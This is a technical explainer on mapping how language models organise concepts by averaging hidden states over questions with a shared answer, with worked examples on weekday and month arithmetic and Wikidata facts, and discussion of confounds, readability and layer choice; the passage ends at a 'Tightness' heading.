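# Averaging hidden states over questions that share an answer: how to map the organisation of concepts in language models

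## What is averaged, and what the averages are meant to show

A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. As it processes the text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Much of interpretability research, the study of how such models work inside, tries to find out what these numbers represent. In one method, researchers record the hidden states for many questions that share an answer and average them. This gives one point for each answer, so the days of the week give seven points. Researchers interpret the arrangement of the points as the way the model organises the concept.

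Most of the evidence on the method comes from three preprints. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) applies it to weekdays, months, letters and ages, and finds the seven days arranged in a ring. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) applies it to factual questions with 62 different answers, which are countries, cities, languages and sports. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examines the weekdays and disputes part of what others had inferred from the ring.

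### One question on its way through a model

Wurgaft and colleagues gave the prompt "Q: What day is two days after Monday? A:" to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model first splits the text into units called tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several; each weekday name is a single token in this model. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for each model (1,600 in the older GPT-2 XL, more in Llama). The vectors pass through 32 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, based on the vectors at that position and earlier ones.

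A hidden state is the vector that a model holds at one token position after one layer. Papers also call it the activation or the residual-stream vector. The prompt above has about a dozen tokens, so a single pass produces roughly four hundred hidden states, and the averaging method uses very few of them.

Hidden states at different positions carry different information. The one at the token "Monday" carries the start day. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a very similar prompt, the model copies the start day to the last position around layers 15 to 17. The model also has to do the sum somewhere in the network, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B does it with the same base-10 addition mechanism that it uses for plain numbers.

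The last position of the prompt, here the colon after "A", is the answer slot. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at this position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, called the output distribution. Gupta and colleagues found that in weekday questions of this form, the seven weekday tokens together receive 0.739 of the probability at the answer slot, compared with 0.021 at the end of ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." So the model is usually about to name a day at the answer slot, and the hidden state must contain something about which day it will be. Wurgaft and colleagues keep one probability for each day and combine the rest into an "other" class, which reduces the distribution to eight numbers.

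### From many questions to one point per answer

An answer group is all the questions in the set that share one answer. For example, seven questions have the answer Wednesday: one day after Tuesday, two days after Monday, three after Sunday, four after Saturday, five after Friday, six after Thursday and seven after Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues group questions by the correct answer, while Rana groups them by the answer the model gave, right or wrong.

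The activation centroid of an answer is the average hidden state of its group at a stated layer and position. In Rana's notation,

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|} \sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q$$

where $a$ is the answer, $Q_a$ its answer group, $|Q_a|$ the number of questions in the group, and $h_q$ the hidden state of question $q$ at the answer slot after the chosen layer. The result, $c_a$, is a vector of the same length as the hidden states, and each of its entries is the mean of the corresponding entries. Another layer gives another centroid.

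The behaviour centroid is the same average, taken over the output distributions. In an invented example, the model assigns Wednesday a probability of 0.9 and Thursday 0.05 on one question whose answer is Wednesday, and 0.5 and 0.35 on another. The average of the two distributions gives Wednesday 0.7 and Thursday 0.2. Each answer then has one point among the hidden states and one among the outputs.

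The reason for averaging is that a single hidden state holds a good deal besides the answer. It may still carry traces of the start day, of the number word and of the phrasing. What differs between the questions should cancel in the average, and what they share should remain. A worked example makes the argument easier to check. Suppose that each hidden state were a plain sum of five vectors,

$$h = m + u_{\text{answer}} + v_{\text{start}} + w_{\text{step}} + e$$

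with $m$ common to all the questions, $u$ depending only on the answer, $v$ only on the start day, $w$ only on the number of days to add, and $e$ a remainder peculiar to the question. Averaging over the Wednesday group leaves $m$ and $u_{\text{Wed}}$ as they are and replaces $v$ and $w$ by their means over the group. In this set of questions every group contains each start day once and each step once. Those means are therefore the same two vectors in all seven groups, and they drop out when one centroid is subtracted from another:

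$$c_{\text{Wed}} - c_{\text{Fri}} = u_{\text{Wed}} - u_{\text{Fri}} + (\bar{e}_{\text{Wed}} - \bar{e}_{\text{Fri}})$$

If the remainders are small on average, the distances between centroids depend on the answers alone.

For this to work, whatever else varies between the questions must occur equally often in every answer group. An imbalance can be hard to spot. If every question had asked for the day two days later, each answer would have had exactly one start day, and the plot would have shown a circle of start days that looked like a circle of answers. Researchers who compare only two groups face the same problem. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses two-option questions and randomises whether "A" or "B" marks the option of interest, since the averages could otherwise differ only because of the letter.

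Even when the questions are balanced, a centroid can contain more than the answer. Real hidden states need not be sums of separate contributions, and if start day and step interact, part of that interaction can remain in the centroid. Averaging also cannot remove anything that always accompanies the answer. Rana points out that the questions behind a centroid share an output word as well as an answer, so a centroid for Argentina might reflect only the model's preparation to write "Argentina".

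Some direct evidence suggests that surrounding text behaves as the argument requires. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday, and read the hidden state at that weekday. Hidden states for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while the centroids of neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the excerpt's mean over the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the context's contribution was therefore a shift common to all seven days. Such a shift does not affect the distances between centroids if the contexts are the same for each day. This supports the method only indirectly, because they measured hidden states at the weekday token rather than at the answer slot.

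### Distance as likeness

The expectation that distances between such points are meaningful comes from psychology. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) placed stimuli in a "psychological space", setting the distances so that the probability that a response learned for one stimulus carries over to another depends only on the distance between them. He found that this probability falls roughly exponentially with distance. Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) belongs to the same tradition, in which a domain such as colour or time has a geometry where closeness represents similarity.

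Wurgaft and colleagues apply this idea to language models. The concept geometry of the weekdays is the pattern of distances among the seven days, counted the shorter way round the week, so Monday is one step from Tuesday and Sunday, and three from Thursday. People's mistakes follow this pattern, in that those who get the current day wrong mostly name a neighbouring day, as Wurgaft and colleagues note from earlier psychological work.

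*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the Wurgaft paper by the interpretability company Goodfire, traces the circle of days to the training text, where "Monday" occurs with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. Llama's outputs follow the same pattern. When it answers "Monday", Sunday and Tuesday get more of the remaining probability than Thursday does. A ring can therefore appear among the behaviour centroids as well as the activation centroids, which makes the two worth comparing.

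*Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, by Tenenbaum and Griffiths, observes that Shepard's original formulation of the psychological theory covered only generalisation from one stimulus to one other, and only stimuli that can be represented as points in a continuous space. Colours plausibly fit in such a space, but it is much less clear that a point between Monday and Tuesday would represent anything.

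### Where the method came from

Averaging hidden states developed in work on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the hidden states, scaled it and added it during a later run. A vector from one pair also includes incidental differences between the two prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition averaged the differences over many pairs, and the overview *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that this gives more robust vectors.

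The difference of means, which does not need paired texts, subtracts the average over texts that lack some property from the average over texts that have it. Where no natural opposite exists, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the average over a sample of training text instead, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar fallback that uses the average over the full dataset. The justification resembles the one for centroids. In *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025), the subtraction is meant to largely cancel shared biases and irrelevant patterns, which correspond to $m$ in the worked example above. Answer centroids extend this slightly by keeping a separate average for each of seven or 62 answers, and the difference between any two of these averages is also a steering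 vector.

The weekday circle has a separate history. Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In large language models, the common assumption was that each concept lies along a single direction. Engels and colleagues looked for exceptions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They clustered dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results along the directions of greatest variation. In GPT-2, one cluster showed the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and others showed the months and the years of the twentieth century.

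That search did not average over questions with a shared answer, so the circle cannot be just a product of the averaging. But the circle it found was at tokens that name a day, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues average at the answer slot, where in most of their questions the answer has not yet appeared in the text.

### Four claims that one picture can seem to support

People could make at least four claims from a plot of seven centroids in a ring, and evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for the next.

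The weakest claim is that the answer can be read from the hidden state. Rana tests this on new questions by measuring how often the hidden state lies nearest the centroid of the answer the model gave, a share he calls readability. It reaches 94% late in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6% to 8% across his four models when he shuffles the answers among the questions. Readability does not depend on the order of the centroids, so seven well-separated centroids in a scrambled order would score equally well. Nor does a tidy ring of centroids guarantee readability, since the individual hidden states can still overlap.

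The averages are also meant to show that the answers are arranged meaningfully, with distances between centroids that match the concept geometry. Weekdays suit this test because everyone agrees on their order in advance. Countries have no such agreed order, and Rana's results do not depend on one. Even if the centroids formed a perfect calendar circle, that shape could come from word statistics in the training text and play no further role in the model.

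A stronger interpretation is that the points between centroids also have meaning. On a smooth curve drawn through the weekday centroids, for example, the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday might represent late Monday evening or uncertainty between the two days. Engels and colleagues reported shifts of this kind for phrases such as "very late on Monday". Gupta and colleagues call this interpretation the "continuous manifold assumption" and argue that it fails for weekdays. The curve itself can't be used to settle the question, because the person fitting it chose what to put between the centroids.

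The strongest claim is that the model uses the arrangement. Plots can't establish this, so testing it requires an intervention, a change to the hidden state while the model runs. GPT-2 has a clean weekday circle, yet in the tests by Engels and colleagues it got only 8 of 49 weekday sums right, when picking days at random would get about 7. Llama-3.1-8B can do many of the sums and has the circle at the start day, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that it calculates through base-10 addition, not by rotating around the circle. Later layers may then use the circle only to identify which day the question named. An intervention can also show that the model uses a point's position without showing that it uses the arrangement. If moving a hidden state to Wednesday's centroid makes the model answer "Wednesday", then the position affects the answer, but we still don't know whether it matters that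 Tuesday's centroid is next to Wednesday's.

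## Choosing the questions and grouping them by answer

The method needs several questions for each answer, and those questions should have as little else in common as possible. Wurgaft and colleagues generate arithmetic questions from templates, so they control exactly which starting values lead to which answers. Rana collects facts about real people, towns, films and companies. His questions are more varied, but he has much less control over which subjects go with which answers.

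### Arithmetic questions from a template

Wurgaft and colleagues use one template for each of four concepts. The weekday and month questions have the form "What day is two days after Monday?" The letter prompts give a starting letter and a step, and end with "The result is letter". The age prompts give Alice's age and how many years older Bob is, and end with "Bob is". The answer slot is a colon for weekdays and months, the word "letter" for letters and the word "is" for ages.

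For each concept, they list every combination of a starting value and a step, then drop those whose result falls outside the set of answers.

| Concept | Starting values | Steps | Answers | Prompts | Prompts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 days | 1 to 7 | 7 days | 49 | 7 |
| Months | 12 months | 1 to 7 | 12 months | 84 | 7 |
| Letters | A to Y | 1 and 2 | C to Z | 48 | 2 |
| Ages | 1 to 99 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 909 | 10 (9 for age 10) |

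In the letter row, the paper's table gives C to Z as the starting letters, but those starts would yield only 45 questions with an answer no later than Z. Taking C to Z as the answers gives the stated 48, and the paper elsewhere counts C to Z as its 24 letter centroids. The total for ages is odd because nobody in the set is aged 0, so age 10 has one question fewer than the others.

These sets are small but complete, since the 49 weekday prompts are all the questions that the template and the seven steps allow.

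### Factual questions with recurring answers

Rana takes 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. The facts cover eight relations, which is Wikidata's term for types of fact. Three relations have countries as answers: a person's citizenship, the country a town is in and the country a film is from. Cities answer questions about birthplaces and company headquarters. Languages answer questions about what a person spoke or wrote and about a film's original language. Sports answer only questions about which sport an athlete plays. There are 62 answers in total, made up of 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports.

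Rana sorts subjects into three bands by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them (1 to 4, 5 to 19, 20 or more). He draws about a third from each band, because models are much more accurate about popular subjects. He keeps only subjects with a single answer, a unique English name and no namesake of the same kind. He also excludes Hindi from the answers for languages people spoke, because a manual check showed that those labels were unreliable.

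Rana asked about each fact in a plain question and up to two rewordings. A language model wrote the rewordings without being told the answer. Rana kept a rewording only if it named the subject exactly, was a question, differed from the plain version and mentioned no candidate answer or the word for its people. Without the last condition, a question about someone's country could have included the phrase "the Argentine writer". Of a possible 4,512 rewordings, 4,323 passed. With the plain questions, that makes 6,579 open questions, or about 106 per answer. Rana also asked about every fact in multiple-choice form, but did not use those prompts to build centroids.

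The arithmetic sets can pair the same starting value with many answers, but a factual set cannot pair the same subject with many answers. Aníbal Ponce, for example, is a citizen of Argentina, so he never appears in a correct group for Japan. Anything his name has in common with other Argentine names therefore stays in the average. The mix of relations can also differ between answers. If most questions about one country concerned films and most about another concerned towns, the difference between their centroids would partly reflect the difference between films and towns. Rana addresses this with separate tests across relations and wordings, not in the design of the set.

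### Grouping by the correct answer or by the given answer

If the model made no mistakes, the two groupings would be identical. Llama-3.1-8B comes fairly close on weekdays. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which uses the same template, reports that the model answers 45 of the 49 questions correctly (92%) for steps of one to seven. For months, with steps of one to twelve, the model answers 82% correctly. Rana's questions are harder, and his four models answer between 48% and 67% of the plain test questions correctly.

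Accuracy also depends on the exact prompt and model. Engels and colleagues gave the slightly older Llama 3 8B a short introduction followed by a question such as "Two days from Monday is". It got only 29 of 49 weekday questions right, but 143 of 144 month questions. So it's worth measuring accuracy on the actual prompts before choosing a label.

When questions are grouped by their correct answer, as they are by Wurgaft and colleagues, the averages include questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model replies "February" to one of the seven questions whose answer is January, and its hidden state for that question lies where February states usually lie. January's centroid then moves a seventh of the way towards February's. If most wrong replies are neighbouring months, these mistakes bring the centroids of neighbouring months closer together and account for some of the calendar order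 in the plot.

The mistakes may also be unevenly spread across the answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* finds that Llama-3.1-8B makes mistakes on month questions only when the count passes December. In the 84-question set, this happens in all seven questions with the answer January and six of the seven with the answer February, but in none with answers from August to December. The centroids for the first months of the year are therefore the most likely to include questions the model answered wrongly.

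Rana groups questions by the answer the model gives, so a question it wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards Chile. This lets him study wrong answers in the same way as right ones. The choice matters because a third to a half of the replies are wrong. Late in the network, centroids built from the true answers identify the true answer in 61% to 75% of test questions, while his standard centroids, built from the given answers, identify the given answer in 86% to 94%.

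This grouping requires a rule for deciding what the model answered. Rana matches the first line of the reply against a hand-made list of names for each answer. He sets aside replies that hedge, refuse or name two answers, which make up 0.2% to 8.7% of replies, depending on the model. If a reply names one answer outside the 62, he counts it as wrong.

Grouping questions by the model's answer has two drawbacks. All the questions in a group lead to the same reply, so some similarity between their late hidden states is unsurprising. The grouping can also unbalance a balanced set of questions. Suppose the model answers "five days after Friday" with Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Tuesday's group then has eight questions, two of which start on Friday and two of which have a step of five. Wednesday's group has six, with no Friday start and no step of five. Subtracting one centroid from the other then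 no longer cancels out the effects of the starting day and the step.

Keeping only the correctly answered questions makes the two labels agree, but it leaves gaps in the same places and removes wrong answers from the study. For the weekday set, where about four questions are affected, the correct answer seems the better label because it preserves the balance. Rana's set has no such balance and a high error rate, so the given answer makes more sense. Computing both versions takes almost no extra work, since they use the same recorded hidden states with different labels. If the two versions look different, the model's mistakes are affecting the results.

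### Answer names, group sizes and wordings

Single-token answers are easiest to work with. At the answer slot the model assigns probabilities only to the next token, so one probability covers the whole of "Wednesday". If two answers began with the same token, as "South Africa" and "South Korea" might, they would share one probability and could not be distinguished. This restricts the behaviour centroids more than the activation centroids, because Rana labels each question from the full reply and so can average hidden states for any answer.

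Group size affects how much of the other material averages away. Suppose that a group has $n$ subjects, each asked about in $k$ wordings, and that each hidden state is the group's true average plus an independent contribution from the subject and another from the wording. If $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are the average squared lengths of those contributions, the expected squared error of the centroid is

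$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

More wordings reduce only the second term. Twenty wordings of one question about Aníbal Ponce would give a precise average for Aníbal Ponce but a poor one for Argentina. Accordingly, Rana builds a centroid only for an answer that the model gave to at least five training questions about at least three different subjects. When he measures readability, he leaves out test questions where the model's answer has no centroid, so his results do not cover answers that a model rarely gives.

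By that standard the letter groups, with two prompts each, would be too small. As a rough guide, the scatter in the web text of Gupta and colleagues is 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are 0.90 of the radius apart. If the contexts were independent, the typical error of a centroid would be 0.46 of the radius with two contexts, 0.25 with seven and 0.09 with fifty. With two, the error would be too large to trust the distances between neighbours. Questions from a single template probably scatter less than web text, so fewer may be enough, but the centroid then describes only that template.

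Wurgaft and colleagues accept this limitation for each of their four concepts. Gupta and colleagues avoid it in one experiment by putting all seven days into each of 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Each day appears once in every template across the 140 prompts, so a template contributes the same thing to every day. Rana's wordings vary more, but each rewording belongs to one subject, so he can't match wordings across answers in this way.

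### Keeping near copies out of the test

Testing whether a centroid represents an answer, and not just the questions used to build it, requires new questions. Rana builds his centroids from questions about half of the subjects and reports every result on questions about the other half. He splits by subject because different questions about the same subject are nearly identical.

A worked example shows how badly a split by question could go wrong. Suppose that hidden states contain no information about the answer at all. Each holds only a vector of length one for its subject, the same in every wording, and the vectors for different subjects are perpendicular. Each centroid averages $n$ training questions about $n$ different subjects. Now take a test question that is a rewording of one of those training questions. Its squared distance from its own group's centroid is

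$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{n-1}{n^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

while its squared distance from every other centroid is $1 + 1/n$. With groups of five, these are 0.8 and 1.2. The test question lies nearest its own group's centroid every time, and readability reaches 100% although the states say nothing about the answers. If all the questions about a subject go to the same side of the split, the squared distance is $1 + 1/n$ for every centroid, and readability falls to chance.

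The same reasoning applies to other kinds of text, but the unit to hold out differs. In an arithmetic set, the natural unit is the starting value. For web excerpts, Gupta and colleagues hold out whole documents. They fit the weekday plane on 16,879 excerpts and analyse 32,799 others, with no document contributing to both groups. Wurgaft and colleagues compute their centroids from all the prompts of a task. That is reasonable for describing the distances within a complete set, but it doesn't show whether another set of questions would give the same distances.

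### When neighbouring answers share their starting values

The month set has twelve starting months but only seven steps. A question whose answer is August can start in any month from January to July, and one whose answer is September in any month from February to August, so the two answers share six of their seven starting months. Because of this overlap, averaging by answer can produce a calendar ring even when the hidden states don't contain the answer.

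To see how, suppose that the hidden state at the answer slot encodes only the starting month, as one of twelve perpendicular vectors of length one. These vectors have no calendar order, since each is equally far from all the others. The centroid of an answer is the average of its seven starting months. If two answers share $s$ of their starting months, the distance between their centroids is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(7-s)}}{7}$$

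| Months between the answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting months shared | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance between centroids | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The distance grows with the number of months between the answers, as the concept geometry predicts. The twelve centroids form a perfectly regular ring in calendar order when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, and these two directions account for 80% of the variation among them. All the order in this example comes from the choice of questions, with nothing added by the model.

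The letters and ages have the same weakness. Neighbouring letters share one of their two starts, which puts their centroids 0.71 apart, while all other pairs are 1.00 apart. Neighbouring ages share nine of ten starts, except ages 10 and 11, because age 10 has only nine. The distance between age centroids is 0.14 for a one-year difference, rises to 0.45 for ten years, and stays there because no starts overlap. The age centroids would follow an open curve in order of age.

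The weekday set avoids the problem because its seven steps cover the whole week, so separate contributions from the starting day and the step cancel. But the balance also depends on how the questions are grouped. In a further experiment on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions into blocks of five steps (1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on) and found a separate circle for each block. Within a block, each answer occurs with only five of the seven starting days. By the calculation above, neighbouring days would then be 0.28 apart and all other pairs 0.40 apart, so a code for the starting day alone could contribute to these circles too.

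There is some evidence that the published month ring is not an artefact. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested months with steps of 1 to 24, so every answer was paired with every starting month twice. A probe trained to find a circle of answers at the answer slot succeeded reliably only from around layers 22 to 25, and Wurgaft and colleagues read their hidden states after layer 28. The starting month also has less influence by then. The model does the addition in layer 18. Just before that layer, replacing the part of the hidden state that encodes the starting month produced the matching new answer in nearly every case. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower. But information that no longer affects the reply can remain in the hidden state and enter the average, so shared starts may have affected the published distances between months by an unknown amount. The risk would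 be much greater for a researcher who used the 84 questions at around layer 17, where the starting month has reached the answer slot but the answer has not yet been computed.

The simplest remedy is to use a full cycle of steps. Engels and colleagues let the month steps run from one to twelve, which makes 144 questions and pairs each answer with each starting month once. Much larger steps reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answers only 49% of the month questions correctly when the steps run from 13 to 24.

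Another remedy is to build two sets of centroids from different starting values, for example one from questions that start in January to June and one from questions that start in July to December. If August's two centroids resemble each other more than they resemble those of other months, after subtracting each set's overall mean, the resemblance cannot come from shared starts. Even in a balanced set, this check can reveal whether the representation of an answer depends on the starting value. The two sets should cover separate stretches of the year instead of alternate months. Engels and colleagues found that the starting months form a circle in the hidden states at their own tokens, so an average over January, March and May could look much like one over February, April and June. The check also works better with 144 questions than with 84, because in the smaller set August has six starts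 in one half of the year and only one in the other.

One can also subtract the effect of the start, as Gupta and colleagues did with the effect of the surrounding text. In the 84-question set, though, the average over all questions that start in March also reflects their answers, April to October. Subtracting that average from the hidden state of each March question would remove some of the answer as well, and would shrink a true ring of answers to about 72% of its radius. A joint fit avoids this by estimating one vector for each answer, one for each start and one for each step together, so that their sums come as close as possible to the recorded hidden states. The answer vectors then replace the centroids.

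For letters and ages, even the joint fit cannot fully separate the effect of the answer from the effects of the start and the step. Bob's age is always Alice's age plus the difference between them, so the average start and average step in each answer group must add up to the answer, and they cannot both be the same for age 30 and age 60. Whichever addition questions are chosen, a part of the hidden state that changes steadily with Bob's age could equally be the sum of a part that follows Alice's age and a part that follows the difference. This problem disappears on a cycle such as the months, because no quantity can keep growing with each month and also return to its starting value after December.

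## Choosing the layer and position, and computing activation centroids

After grouping the questions, the researcher runs the model on each prompt, saves the hidden state at one position after every layer, and averages the saved vectors within each group to get its centroid at each layer. Rana saves the vectors in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. In that format, 256 plus 1 rounds to 256, so a long running sum can stop growing. Converting the vectors to 32-bit numbers before averaging them is safer.

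Choosing which layer and position to read from is the harder decision. The centroids from the same 49 weekday questions can form a ring of starting days, a ring of answers, or seven points almost on top of one another, depending on the layer, the position and how the questions are grouped.

### The weekday token and the answer slot

In "Q: What day is two days after Monday? A:", the token "Monday" comes three positions before the answer slot. Gupta and colleagues tested how accurately they could recover the day from the hidden state at each of these positions in Llama-3.1-8B. At the weekday token, accuracy was 1.000 from layer 2 onwards. At the answer slot, it was 0.122 at layer 2, slightly below the one in seven expected from guessing, and did not exceed 0.80 until layer 18.

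Before the first layer, the vector at the answer slot represents only the colon, so it is identical in all 49 prompts and contains no information about the question. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, has to bring in the starting day and the step, and the model then has to add them.

The grouping has to match the information that the hidden states hold at the chosen position. Suppose the hidden states at the weekday token hold only the starting day, but we group them by answer. Each answer group in the balanced set contains every starting day once, so all seven centroids equal the same average and the ring shrinks to a point. The individual hidden states still identify the starting day perfectly, but we have to group by starting day to map it.

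Other positions may hold very little information about the day. In web text, Gupta and colleagues could identify the weekday almost perfectly at its own token, but their accuracy at the tokens after it was mostly at chance. At layer 28, the ring's radius at those later tokens was about a tenth of its radius at the weekday token. The next word depends on the day in a weekday question but rarely does in ordinary text.

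### What the answer slot holds at different layers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that the step reaches the answer slot at layer 15, shortly before the addition in layer 18. When the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes the answer right after layer 18, the model gave the matching new answer in nearly every case. However, the circle of answers appears only at layers 22 to 25.

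In between, the model represents the result as an ordinary sum. August is the eighth month, so for "six months after August" the model first computes 14, which later layers convert into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different outputs.

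A centroid at layer 18 can therefore average two different codes. In the 84-question month set, five of the seven questions whose answer is March have the sum 15, and two have the sum 3. March's centroid would be a weighted average of the codes for 15 and 3, while August's would reflect only the code for 8. The distance between the two centroids would depend partly on how many questions run past December.

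The gap between layers 18 and 22 also shows that an answer can be readable before the answers form a calendar circle, although the size of the gap is approximate because the two papers used different tests. Readability alone is therefore not enough for choosing a layer to study how the answers are arranged.

### Measuring readability

Rana measures readability at every layer. For each test question $q$, he finds the answer whose centroid lies nearest to the hidden state:

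$$\hat{a}_q = \underset{a \in A_q}{\arg\min}\ \lVert W(h_q) - W(c_a) \rVert$$

As before, $h_q$ is the hidden state and $c_a$ the centroid, both at the same layer. $A_q$ contains the answers of the same kind as the model's answer, for example the 24 countries. $W$ is a rescaling called whitening. Readability is the share of test questions for which $\hat{a}_q$ is the model's answer.

Comparing only answers of the same kind makes it harder to beat chance. If all 62 answers were candidates, a hidden state that encoded only whether the question concerned a country or a sport would be enough to beat random guessing. Within a kind, random guessing is correct 4% of the time for countries and 10% for sports.

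Whitening is necessary because a few coordinates of the hidden state take much larger values than the rest and would otherwise dominate every distance. In an invented example with two coordinates and two answers, A and B, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the answer, but the centroids happen to lie at 5 for A and −5 for B. The second has a standard deviation of 1.8 and separates the answers well, with centroids at 1.5 for A and −1.5 for B. A hidden state at (−80, 1.5) that belongs to A is still closer to B's centroid. Its squared distance from A's centroid is larger by 1,591, because the first coordinate adds 1,600 more to the squared distance from A than from B, while the second adds only 9 more to the squared distance from B. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces these differences to 0.16 and 2.8, so A's centroid becomes the nearer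 one.

Rana does this along principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which the hidden states vary most. He finds them separately at each layer from the training questions and keeps the first 128. Written out, the whitened position along component $k$ is

$$W(h)_k = \frac{v_k \cdot (h - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{0.9\,\lambda_k + 0.1\,\bar{\lambda}}}$$

where $v_k$ is the direction of the component, $\bar{h}$ the mean training state, $\lambda_k$ the variance along the component and $\bar{\lambda}$ the average variance. The 10% share of the average variance keeps nearly flat directions from being stretched too far. A direction with a thousandth of the average variance would otherwise be stretched 32 times as much as an average one; with the adjustment, the factor is about 3.

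Whitening helps with reading answers but can ruin a map of distances, especially in a small set. The hidden states of 49 weekday prompts vary in at most 48 directions. Keeping all 48 and giving each the same variance would put every pair of hidden states exactly the same distance apart. The seven centroids would also be equally far apart, so any ring would disappear, whatever the model had computed. Rana is far from this extreme, with roughly 3,300 training questions for 128 components. For the weekday set, it's better to measure the distances between centroids without whitening.

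### The onset layer

The onset layer is the first layer at which readability reaches the midpoint between chance and its peak:

$$R(\ell) \ge \frac{R_{\text{chance}} + R_{\text{peak}}}{2}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, chance is around 7% and readability peaks at 94%, so the midpoint is about 50%. Readability rises from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, which makes layer 15 the onset layer. Rana finds a similar jump in all four models.

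| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 42 | 16 |
| Onset layer | 15 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| Onset as share of depth | 47% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at onset | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Peak readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| At 90% depth, given-answer centroids | 94% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
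| At 90% depth, true-answer centroids | 75% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Plain questions answered correctly | 63% | 58% | 67% | 48% |

The evidence for a jump is the size of the single step, which is 39 percentage points in three of the models and 48 in Gemma. An onset layer alone isn't enough, because the midpoint rule would also return one for a curve that rose steadily. The onset's depth varies too much to carry over from one model to another. Assuming that the answer appears halfway through would be right for Llama-3.1-8B but six layers too early for Qwen.

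Rana chooses the onset layer using only the training subjects. He builds centroids from half of them and measures readability on the other half. Choosing the layer on the test questions would favour layers that happened to do well on those questions. For example, if 32 layers were equally good and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about four points too high on average. Measurement errors are usually similar in neighbouring layers, so the real effect should be smaller.

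Before the jump, readability is already 20% to 55%, which is more than Rana gets from shuffled answers or from the question text alone. Readability doesn't grow as the jump approaches. He suggests that this early signal comes from information the model associates with the subject's name before it retrieves the fact. The answer may move from earlier positions to the answer slot at the onset, but he has not tested this.

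The readability of sports jumps by only 7 to 19 points, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. At 90% of depth it is 63% to 90%, compared with 89% to 94% for the other kinds. Sports are the only answers that are not names, but they also come from a single relation and number at most ten, so Rana can't tell whether the type of word or the small set explains the difference. A readability curve that pools all kinds of answer hides this difference, so it makes sense to plot each kind separately.

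At least one much larger model also has a sharp transition. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used trained probes, not centroids, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The answers became readable at around layer 20 and remained so up to layer 60. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder science test, the probes worked in the same layers but less accurately, and the answer emerged much more gradually. The single-layer jump may therefore be partly specific to short questions that the model can answer by recalling one fact.

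### Centroids of true answers and given answers

In the table above, Rana's true-answer centroids identify the true answer 19 to 25 points less often than his standard centroids identify the given answer. We would expect this gap if a late hidden state mainly reflects the upcoming reply. When the model is about to say "Chile" about a citizen of Argentina, the hidden state would lie near the other Chile states, so the nearest centroid would be Chile's rather than Argentina's.

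The true-answer figures are still 6 to 13 points above the models' accuracy. This could mean that some hidden states lie nearest the true answer even when the model gives a different answer. But the comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures cover only the plain questions, while the readability figures also include rewordings and leave out some answers.

With error rates like Rana's, the true answer could be hard to read from the hidden state either because the state is poorly organised or because the model often gets the facts wrong. Measuring how readable the model's own answer is distinguishes these two explanations.

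### Tightness

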